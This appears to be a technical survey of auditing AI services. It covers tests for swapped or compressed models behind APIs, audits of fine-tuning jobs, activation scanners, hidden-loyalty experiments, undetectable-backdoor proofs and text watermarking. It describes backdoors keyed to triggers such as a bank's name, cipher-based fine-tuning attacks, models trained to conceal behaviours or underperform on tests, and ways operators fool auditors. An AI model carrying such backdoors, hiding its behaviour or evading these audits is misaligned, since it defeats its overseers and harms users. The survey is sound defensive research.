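In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. To score an answer, they find each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens, then average the logarithms of those ranks. They then calculate the fraction of the 100 trusted answers that scored lower than the service's answer.

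If the service runs the declared model, its answer is one more draw from the same source, so this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the fractions should fall in each tenth of the range. If a different model wrote the answers, the fractions will tend to bunch together, often near 1. A standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

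The rank test sends each prompt to the service only once, and the prompts can be ordinary questions, so the operator is unlikely to recognise the test. The MMD test sends the same prompts repeatedly, which is easier to spot. The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting. One service left out the space at the start of every answer, and the MMD test rejected it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rejection rate fell to about 21%.

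The test's average detection rate, taken over every share of diverted requests from none to all, was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden system prompts that disabled a model's safeguards. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits, and at most 0.13 for models compressed to 8 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that neither test needs the shared random seeds that recomputation uses. But both tests can show only that the answers are statistically typical of the declared model.

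### Where the trusted answers come from

The rank test needs the declared weights on the tester's own machine, which limits it to models that anyone can download. The MMD test needs only answers from a source the tester trusts, such as a local copy, the developer's official service, or the same service at an earlier date.

Someone checking a reseller for a swapped model can compare its answers with those from the official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where the model tends to give the same answer each time and a cheaper model gives a different one. In its tests, the method detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 honest services.

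A tester can compare a service with its own past outputs, without any other source for comparison. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 services over more than four months and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The method uses the token probabilities that some operators return with their answers. It would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method with similar accuracy that costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

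Customers of the coding assistant are in the weakest position because the firm keeps the assistant's weights secret and the only official service is the one under suspicion. Monitoring might reveal a change on the day the engineer loaded her model, but the firm could reply that it often updates the assistant. If she loaded it before monitoring began, monitoring would not show the change.

### Slight changes and partial diversion

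In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods a customer can use to detect a swapped model. The substitutes they considered were a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from another family, and a fine-tuned version. Their experiments concentrated on compressed versions, which save the operator money and change the answers only slightly.

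| Method | Result against a compressed version |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | Usually names the right family; under 5% success on size or compression |
| Compare scores on standard tests | Usually too close to separate, such as 78.2% and 77.8% for Llama 3 70B on MMLU |
| Turn off random sampling and compare the text exactly | Unusable, because no service ever matched the local copy exactly |
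| MMD test | Some success on large models; detection rate below 20% on smaller ones |
| Compare token probabilities | The most sensitive, but needs the declared weights and an operator that supplies the probabilities |

Asking the model to identify itself is an especially easy test to defeat, because the operator can use a system prompt to instruct it to give another name. The operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that attestation was the most robust option. On a protected NVIDIA GPU handling 64 requests at once, it reduced throughput by less than 3%.

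Diverting only some requests weakens the MMD test quickly. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the detection rate was about 5%, no better than the false positive rate. The formula explains why. If the operator sends a random fraction *f* of requests to a substitute with distribution *R*, the service's distribution is (1 − *f*)*P* + *fR*, and

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = *f*² · MMD²(*P*, *R*)

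With 20% diverted, only 4% of the original signal is left. With 10% diverted, 1% is left.

Counting unusual answers instead of averaging over all of them works better. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, give each answer the score

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

where *sₜ* is how surprising token *t* is to the declared model, *Hₜ* is how surprising a token at that point should be on average, and *σₜ*² is how much that surprise normally varies. They first find the temperature that brings the scores as close as possible to balancing out at zero, because an honest operator may use an unusual setting that shifts every answer. They then count the answers that still score above 3. Depending on the model and the type of request, the test raises an alarm at more than five to eight such answers in 200.

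When 10% of requests were diverted, a test using 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The MMD and rank tests detected no substitutions in comparable trials after Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. The false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary commercial services.

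Detection was much less reliable when the operator diverted only 5% of requests, with detection rates from 0% to 96% depending on the substitute. One substitute, the previous release of the declared Qwen model as served by its developer, almost always went undetected when it gave long answers, even when the operator diverted a quarter of requests. The method also requires the declared model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that needs only the returned text. The tester asks the service for random numbers or strings, looks for the model's characteristic patterns in choosing them, and estimates what fraction of requests the operator diverts.

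### Permitted changes that look like substitution

An operator can greatly change a service's answers without changing the model. A coding agent's operator may turn off step-by-step reasoning to save time, add a system prompt, or serve a compressed version that the developer has approved. Most tests compare the service with one fixed configuration of the declared model, so they flag these changes as fraud.

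In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six published tests on an honest service using Qwen3.5-27B. All six wrongly flagged a swapped model in at least one permitted configuration. The MMD test, the rank test and the random-number test did so in every audit where the operator had switched reasoning off. The knowledge-edge test, which had produced no false positives in its own evaluation, did so in 67.5% of audits in one of the model's standard reasoning settings.

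When Lu and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour with only the default configuration, quadrupling the size of the audit raised the average false positive rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. An honest service in another configuration does behave differently from the default, and a larger sample shows the difference more clearly. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest service missed about three-quarters of the substitutes, because some permitted changes altered the agent's behaviour more than real tampering did.

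Their remedy is to write down the permitted configurations in advance, in what they call a deployment contract. The auditor runs the genuine model in each of the six to nine configurations on the list, then compares the service with each one separately. For configuration *g*, a shuffling test like the one for MMD gives a value *p_g*, which is small when the service's behaviour does not fit that configuration. The auditor accuses the operator only if

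max *p_g* ≤ *α*

where *α* is the highest acceptable rate of false accusation, usually 5%. In other words, every permitted configuration has to fail as an explanation. An honest service is actually running one of them, and the test wrongly rejects that one at most 5% of the time. The chance of rejecting all of them cannot be higher, so the limit on false accusation holds for any size of audit.

The auditor gives the agent programming tasks and records how it works, including how many calls it makes and when it runs tests. The auditor also asks separate questions to check other traits of the model. All the evidence must fit a single permitted configuration, so a substitute can't pass by matching one in its working habits and another in its answers.

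Lu and colleagues tested their method on eight declared models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. Its average AUC was 0.992, while none of the earlier tests reached 0.77. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 97% of substitutes. Its measured false positive rate was statistically consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 combinations, although in one it was 7.1%. Lu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to requiring all the evidence to fit the same configuration. When each kind of evidence could fit a different configuration, the rate in that combination fell to 2.4%, but the test missed more substitutes disguised in a permitted configuration. The method was weakest on models made by blending the declared model's weights with those of a close relative, for which the AUC was 0.877.

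It also worked fairly well when the operator sent only half the traffic to a substitute model. A small audit detected the swap at least 88% of the time, and an audit four times as large always did. But an operator that recognises the separate questions can answer them with the genuine model. When the operator did this for half of them, the detection rate for a 4-bit version of Qwen fell to 15%. Tasks drawn from real software projects helped to disguise the audit. A program trained to spot audits recognised almost none of these tasks, but almost all the artificial ones.

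The 5% limit depends on the contract listing every reasonable change an operator might make, because the test may flag an unlisted one as a violation. For models with secret weights, Lu and colleagues take their genuine answers from the developer's own service, so the method can detect a swap by a reseller but not one by the developer.

### Checking only the reasoning summary

Many services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside each answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) check the model's identity from this summary alone. Their method first requires considerable preparation with the operator's help.

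Before the service launches, an auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own list of tokens, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. Later the auditor counts how many tokens in a summary are on the declared model's list, *C*, and computes

*z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and the typical variation for genuine summaries of that length. A low score suggests that another model wrote the summary. The answer itself carries no signal, so its quality hardly changes.

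In tests on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the average detection rate was 99.9% for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for code, at a false positive rate of 1%. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference, but rewriting the summaries with many different words cut average detection to 79%. A substitute model trained to imitate the genuine summaries passed up to 63% of the time.

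The larger weakness is that nothing shows that the same model produced the summary and the answer. A dishonest operator could use the declared model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their check would not reveal this. The check is also poorly suited to detecting the engineer's fine-tune, because it identifies a model by family and size, and her version matches the approved one in both.

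### When one request in 10,000 is affected

All these tests look for differences that show up in ordinary use. Suppose again that the firm sends only requests mentioning the bank to the engineer's model, and that these are one request in 10,000. By the same formula as for random rechecks, a tester who sends *n* typical requests reaches her model at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| Requests sent | Chance of at least one affected answer |
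|---|---|
| 200 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At the prices Mei and colleagues paid, sending 30,000 requests would cost between about $1 and $23. Noticing the three or so affected answers would be harder. If 1% of an honest service's answers look unusual, the tester would expect about 300 unusual answers. That number would typically vary by about 17 from one audit to the next, so three more would not be noticeable.

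To find such a small increase reliably, the tester needs far more data. If *b* is the normal rate of unusual answers and *f* is the affected fraction, a test with a 5% false positive rate and a 95% detection rate needs roughly

*n* ≈ 10.8 · *b*(1 − *b*) / *f*²

requests. With *b* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.0001, that is about 11 million. Even then, the tester would have to know the honest rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, and a small permitted change of settings could easily shift it by more than that. This calculation also generously assumes that every affected answer looks unusual. Code with a security hole may look perfectly normal to a statistical test.

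Detection is more likely if the firm uses the engineer's model for every request, because Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can leave traces in unrelated answers. A careful engineer could reduce those traces by including the approved model's normal answers in her training data. One of the altered models that Lu and colleagues tested was designed to preserve the original's behaviour. Watching the agent work caught it in at most 17.5% of audits, even with the larger audit. The full method caught it, but partly by using questions that required the original weights.

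The bank's own programmers may mention its name in most of their requests, so a test using their prompts would trigger the backdoor and reach the altered model almost immediately. They could test without a trusted copy of the approved model by sending each programming task twice, once with the bank's name and once with an invented name, and comparing how often the resulting code has security holes. This works only if the tester guesses the trigger, which is very unlikely for an obscure string such as "var_47".

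## Examining a model for signs of covert fine-tuning

A tester who can only send prompts is unlikely to find an obscure trigger. An examiner who has the model's weights has more evidence to study, especially if they also have the original model or the data used to change it. In tests so far, the training data has been the most useful of these, while access to the weights has helped less consistently than one might expect.

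### Auditing a fine-tuning job

An operator that sells fine-tuning as a service can screen its customers' training examples and reject harmful ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that current defences are ineffective, because attackers can plant harmful behaviour using data that looks harmless.

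Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that examines the whole job instead of one example at a time. It has the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and it can use six tools:

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the full dataset, which other models write after reading all of it in parts
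- put the same question to both models
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and count how often a model complies
- run that test in an adapted form, for example with a trigger phrase from the training data added to every request
- write and run Python code, mainly to encode and decode messages

The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, uses the tools in any order for about 20 turns and then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

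Egler and colleagues tested it on eight attacks from earlier research. Two taught a model to drop its safeguards when it saw a certain kind of system prompt. Two taught it to hold harmful conversations in code, one with a substitution cipher and the other with messages hidden in verse. Another mixed harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, where they made up 1% of the data. Two trained a model on insecure code, which can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, and in one of these the bad behaviour depended on a trigger phrase. The last trained a model on number sequences written by a misbehaving model, which can pass on that model's traits even though the numbers look harmless.

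The study also included five benign fine-tunes, trained on general instructions, examples of helpful answers, facts about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covered more than 1,400 audits.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate with no false positives | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
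|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With questions alone, the agent found almost nothing, because most of the altered models behave normally until someone uses the right code or trigger. It learned what to try from the training data. In one audit, it worked out the substitution cipher from three examples, encoded a harmful question and sent it to both models. The original model did not understand the question, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. The summaries exposed the buried 1%. With all the tools, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time, but it did worst on the number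 sequences, where the data contains no hint of what the model has learned.

These results are encouraging for the case of the coding-assistant engineer. Her training data would pair the bank's name with security holes in a few thousand examples, and an agent that read them could test the model with and without the name. But the examiner would have her data only if the firm's systems had kept a copy, because she isn't a customer uploading a file to another company's service.

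The false positive rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because Egler and colleagues measured them on 100 audits of five benign models. A rate of 1% is therefore a single false alarm, and setting the threshold high enough to avoid it cut the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Combining audits seems to make the scores steadier. Using only the training data and questions, a further agent that reviewed ten separate audits of each job before giving a final score caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. A single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

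### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. With a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the agent flags about 6 of the malicious jobs and about 100 of the harmless ones, so only about 1 in 19 flagged jobs is malicious.

A company that automatically rejected every flagged job would mostly turn away innocent customers, but it could reasonably have its staff look into 106 jobs. The four malicious jobs that get through are a more serious problem, particularly since an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of being caught, independently of the others, an attacker with three accounts has an 82% chance of getting at least one model past the agent.

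Auditing the flagged jobs a second time would help a great deal if the errors were random, leaving about three malicious jobs and one innocent one. However, Egler and colleagues found that some false alarms had a real cause, which a second audit could well find again. The Kashmiri model, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Even ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safeguards. A persistent auditor can also prompt an innocent model into behaving badly and then blame the fine-tuning.

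### Without the training data

If the training data is missing, an examiner can still compare the fine-tuned model with the original. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that gives both models a list of possible tasks, measures how much their next-token probabilities differ on each, and then compares sample answers on the tasks that changed most. It can find biased content that doesn't depend on a trigger. Innocent fine-tuning also changes a model, so the method sometimes flags words that the model picked up from legitimate training. The examiner also has to think of the right task in advance, so the engineer's backdoor would show up only if the list included code for the bank.

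The largest comparison so far only partly supports Banerjee and Aarne's expectation that white-box methods would find what black-box tests miss. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

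The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual conversation format, and it did not look inside the suspect model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. They made almost no difference on a comparable group that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent rarely used it, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

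A newer technique adds weights to the suspect model to make it describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model into hundreds of versions with known behaviours. They then trained one small set of added weights that, when attached to any of these versions, made it describe its own behaviour. An examiner can attach the same weights to a suspect model derived from the same original and ask it whether it does anything unusual.

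On the AuditBench models, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be only about one percentage point. The results on cipher attacks are more impressive, because the examiner needs no training data. Across nine models that answered harmful requests in cipher, the method identified the missing safeguards in 57.8% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on seven of the nine, though it never mentioned the ciphers.

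However, these self-descriptions are often wrong. Two models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the tool reported such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers. It also reported it in 15.8% of answers from models that had other hidden behaviours but did not underperform. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an examiner would wrongly flag a model that has none.

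The tool also works less well if the behaviour was already in the original model. In two such cases, the share of answers that described the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% and from 26% to 10%. This matters if the engineer planted her backdoor early enough that the approved model also contains it, because an examiner would use that model as the clean original.

### Measuring internal activity

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Safety training tends to separate the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones, and some methods of removing safeguards undo this separation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for this loss of separation.

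The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner averages the activations for each side, draws a line from the harmless average to the harmful one, and finds where every prompt falls along it. The separation is

(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) / *σ*

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts and *σ* is the typical spread within each group. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, and a value below 2 suggests that it has no working safety training. If the examiner has a clean copy of the model, the scanner also checks whether the line still points in roughly the same direction. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

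Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Six of the seven ordinary chat models scored between 4.5 and 8.4 on harmful content. The seventh, a Mistral model, scored 1.39. Nobody had tampered with it, but it complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests, so the low score was still informative. Models without safety training and two "uncensored" models scored below 1.4.

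Two altered models passed with high scores while complying with almost every harmful request. One was a version of Gemma with its tendency to refuse removed. Messenger counts it as caught by the comparison with a clean copy, because its similarity to that copy was below the required 0.8 in most layers and as low as 0.70 in places. But the average across layers was 0.83, and the separation had changed by about 15%, within the 20% limit, so the model would have passed on those two figures. The other model, DarkIdol, had nearly normal internal activity, and Messenger accepts that the scanner cannot detect that kind of change.

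Messenger tested the scanner by setting the thresholds on 13 of the models and classifying the remaining one, repeating this for each model. The scanner was right 10 times out of 14. The measurements also depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and in 62% of cases the margin of error included the pass mark. Messenger sensibly makes no claim about the false positive rate in general, because even if six innocent models all pass, the true rate could still be as high as 39%. A scanner with that rate would clear all six about one time in 20.

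The engineer's model would probably pass the scan too, because she had no reason to change its refusals and the scanner has no prompts about code for a bank.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a more general comparison of a fine-tuned model with its original. The examiner runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both models and, for each prompt *x*, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a middle layer:

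Δ*h*(*x*) = *h*_tuned(*x*) − *h*_base(*x*)

A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the original model's activations, breaks this difference into features. The method discards features that seem to reflect style and formatting, and uses the squared size of what is left as the score. It flags a model whose average score is unusually high compared with that of a clean fine-tune. It doesn't require prompts labeled as harmful, and it can flag a model before the model writes anything harmful.

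Parekh fine-tuned four small models, with 0.5 to 2 billion weights, on medical advice that included some harmful examples. On the main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the method separated contaminated from clean versions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Checking the model's written answers for harm detected nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. On another model, SmolLM2, the AUC was only about 0.82, because scores for clean versions varied much more.

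The AUC also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned the main model with LoRA at rank 4. This is a significant weakness because LoRA is so widely used. Parekh argues that such a small change to the weights also limits how much harm an attacker can plant. That seems optimistic, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted all 14 of their hidden behaviours with LoRA, although at a higher rank.

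The evidence on false positives is thin here too. Apart from clean medical advice, the only innocent fine-tunes were a legal persona and random tokens. Neither raised the score, but a company's customers fine-tune models for thousands of purposes, some of which change a model far more than a new persona does. Parekh gives a false positive rate below 2.5%, but that figure follows from the choice of threshold and assumes that clean scores are normally distributed. Parekh did not test the method on a large model, and training the autoencoder for one would take more work.

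### Narrow secret loyalties

To test how well auditors can find secret loyalties, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged extreme action. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not.

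They then audited the models as if they knew more and more about the secret. At each level of knowledge, they tried five techniques with prepared prompts, such as asking directly, starting the model's answer for it, or letting it write the user's side of the conversation.

| What the auditor knows | Detection rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
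| The above, and the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| That loyalties exist, and which politician this one favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each technique was tried only 30 times on each model, so the zeros do not rule out a low success rate. But Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds longer conversations, did no better, and at these four levels it gave the altered models scores close to those of the unaltered ones.

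The loyalty appeared regularly only when Petri was given both the politician's name and the activating condition, and then in 40% to 50% of audits. This rate was hard to interpret because the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits. Lamerton and Roger got a clearer result by substituting other politicians' names. With prepared prompts, the altered 7-billion-weight model showed loyalty to the intended politician 18% of the time and to four others 4% to 8% of the time. An auditor with a specific suspicion could confirm it this way, but trying every plausible person with every plausible condition would take far too much computing.

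Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were.

| Harmful share of the data | Conversations given the top rating | Of those, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger suggest that a single flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But two ordinary conversations also got the top rating in each mixture, so innocent datasets would trigger investigations too. Still, an investigator can read the flagged conversations and see what they would train a model to do, which is much easier than guessing a politician and a condition.

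The numbers are very small, and these conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. A loyalty that led to slightly kinder coverage of a politician would leave less obvious traces in the data. The conference version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that auditors will probably need both data monitoring and white-box methods, although its experiments included no white-box methods.

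### Backdoors that no examiner could find

Better tools may improve all these results, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

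"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. One covers an examiner with black-box access and applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The rigged model treats part of each input as a possible digital signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the rigged and honest models differ. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who could read the model's code might still notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

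The other result covers an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly but starts it from rigged numbers that look random instead of truly random ones. The proof assumes that certain problems are infeasible to solve, either problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or a problem about finding hidden clusters in random graphs. It applies only to two simple types of neural network whose first layer keeps its starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because large language models adjust all their layers over a long training run.

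The theorem therefore does not show that backdoors in today's chatbots, or the backdoors people actually plant, are undetectable. The engineer's trigger is a bank's name, which ordinary users type every day, so anyone who tests code for that bank can set it off. The theorem also covers only what an examiner can learn from the model, so a log entry or a witness could still reveal the backdoor. Requiring proof that the training followed an agreed procedure could also reveal it, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers too, for example by having the customer supply them.

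*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. To plant such a backdoor, the attacker's training procedure must learn the trigger rule from these examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because they enter through the model's design or its random numbers.

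Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. For a simple secret rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. For a rule related to a hard cryptographic problem, neither side's models did better than guessing.

Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule rather than detecting the backdoor, and it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. The engineer's training data would give an examiner thousands of examples, but an examiner who had only her model's weights would first have to find inputs that activate the backdoor.

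## Watermarks in AI-generated text and files

Investigators who examine weights or training data already have a suspect model. When an investigator has only a piece of writing, a text watermark can help determine whether an AI system produced it. The watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator's software places in a model's choice of words, and someone with a secret key can test for it.

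Suppose a council tells residents that its planning officers write every decision letter themselves, but a local newspaper suspects that a chatbot writes them. The newspaper cannot inspect the council's computers, but it can collect the letters. If they carry a model's watermark, the council has probably been using that model without saying so. The watermark would not show that the use was wrong, since an officer might have drafted the letters and used the model only to translate them.

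A watermark also doesn't show whether someone has altered the model. The software usually adds the mark while it picks each word, after the model has calculated the probabilities, so the engineer's backdoored coding assistant would produce the same mark as the approved version.

Watermarks would make some cases of resale easier to detect. ThreatDown's researchers had to trace the criminal chatbot Kriminal.ai to Grok by other means. If Grok's text had carried a watermark, xAI could have tested the chatbot's replies for it. A missing watermark can also help to some extent, because a customer who pays a reseller for a watermarked model and gets long essays with no watermark has good reason to suspect that the reseller substituted another model.

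### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has watermarked text from the company's Gemini models since 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose each next word. It does not add hidden characters or change the model's weights.

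Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. A simplified version of SynthID-Text then goes through four steps:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few words to make a seed.
2. From the seed it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate word. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding words always give the same scores.
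3. It draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities. Both may be the same word.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

The full method draws more candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them, with new scores in each round.

This procedure keeps each word's overall probability the same. The two draws are both "overcast" 36% of the time, both "grey" 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. Across many sentences, the scores favour each word equally often, so "overcast" wins half of the mixed draws, which is 24% of all draws. Adding the 36% gives the original 60%.

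The pattern shows up in the scores of the chosen words. An ordinary writer's word has a score of 1 half the time. When the two candidates differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both candidates have 0, so the probability rises to 75%. The overall share of chosen words with a score of 1 is

0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.62

To test a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the score of every word in its context, then averages the scores. It doesn't need the model. Unmarked text would average close to 0.5, and a higher average suggests that the text is watermarked.

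### How many matches are enough

Call a word with a score of 1 a match. If half the choices match by chance, the usual measure of how surprising *m* matches in *n* choices would be is

*z* = (*m* − *n*/2) / (√*n* / 2)

For 120 matches in 200 choices, *z* is 20 / 7.07, or 2.8. For 600 in 1,000, it is 100 / 15.8, or 6.3. Both texts have a 60% match rate, but the longer one gives far stronger evidence. Unmarked text would reach the first score about three times in 1,000 and the second less than once in a billion. A newspaper that tested 10,000 human-written letters and accused everyone whose letter scored at least 2.8 would wrongly accuse about 28 people.

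A text watermark can only be detected from words that the writer could easily have swapped for others. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph of 55 words, eight of which have a natural alternative. At that rate, 200 free choices would take nearly 1,400 words. Seven of the eight words match the watermark in the marked paragraph, and four match in the unmarked one. Seven or more matches in eight would happen by luck about once in 28 tries, so a single paragraph is weak evidence. The full SynthID-Text tournament gives each word several scores instead of one, so it needs less text.

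The newspaper can also test its letters together. If a typical letter has 100 free choices and 55 of them match, *z* is only 1, too low to stand out. Forty such letters have 2,200 matches in 4,000 choices, which raises *z* to 6.3. But official letters reuse standard phrases, and a repeated phrase always gets the same scores. The newspaper should count each phrase only once, or a template sentence that scores high by chance could look like overwhelming evidence.

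### Passages with nothing to choose

*Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the Oxford protein researchers' blog BLOPIG, explains the main limit of watermarking text: "a watermark can only hide in freedom the model already has." If the model gives "Mathematica" a 99% probability after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", two draws from the model differ only about 2% of the time, and the match rate rises from 50% to 50.5%. A detector would need about 80,000 such choices to reach a *z* of 2.8.

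Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a formula for this limit. TextSeal is Meta's watermark, and it builds on a method that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed in 2022. Each candidate word *v* gets a keyed pseudo-random number *Rᵥ* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the largest *Rᵥ* raised to the power 1/*pᵥ*, where *pᵥ* is the model's probability for that word. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for the words in the text. Unmarked text of *T* tokens scores *T* on average, while marked text scores at least

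*T* + (π²/6 − 1)*H*

where *H* measures how uncertain the model was over the whole passage. The bracket comes to about 0.64. When the model is certain of every word, *H* is zero and the formula guarantees no signal at all. TextSeal's detector therefore estimates the uncertainty at each word with a smaller model and gives more weight to the words where there was a real choice.

Factual passages, short passages and computer code all have this problem. Code often has to be exact, so Anthropic expects most of the watermark in a program to be in places such as the comments. A watermark is therefore a poor way to find undeclared AI code, because a programmer can delete the comments without affecting the program.

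Proofreading is a similar case. When a model corrects the commas in someone's essay, it copies the words, so it gives each one a probability close to 1. The few corrections may contain too little of the watermark to detect.

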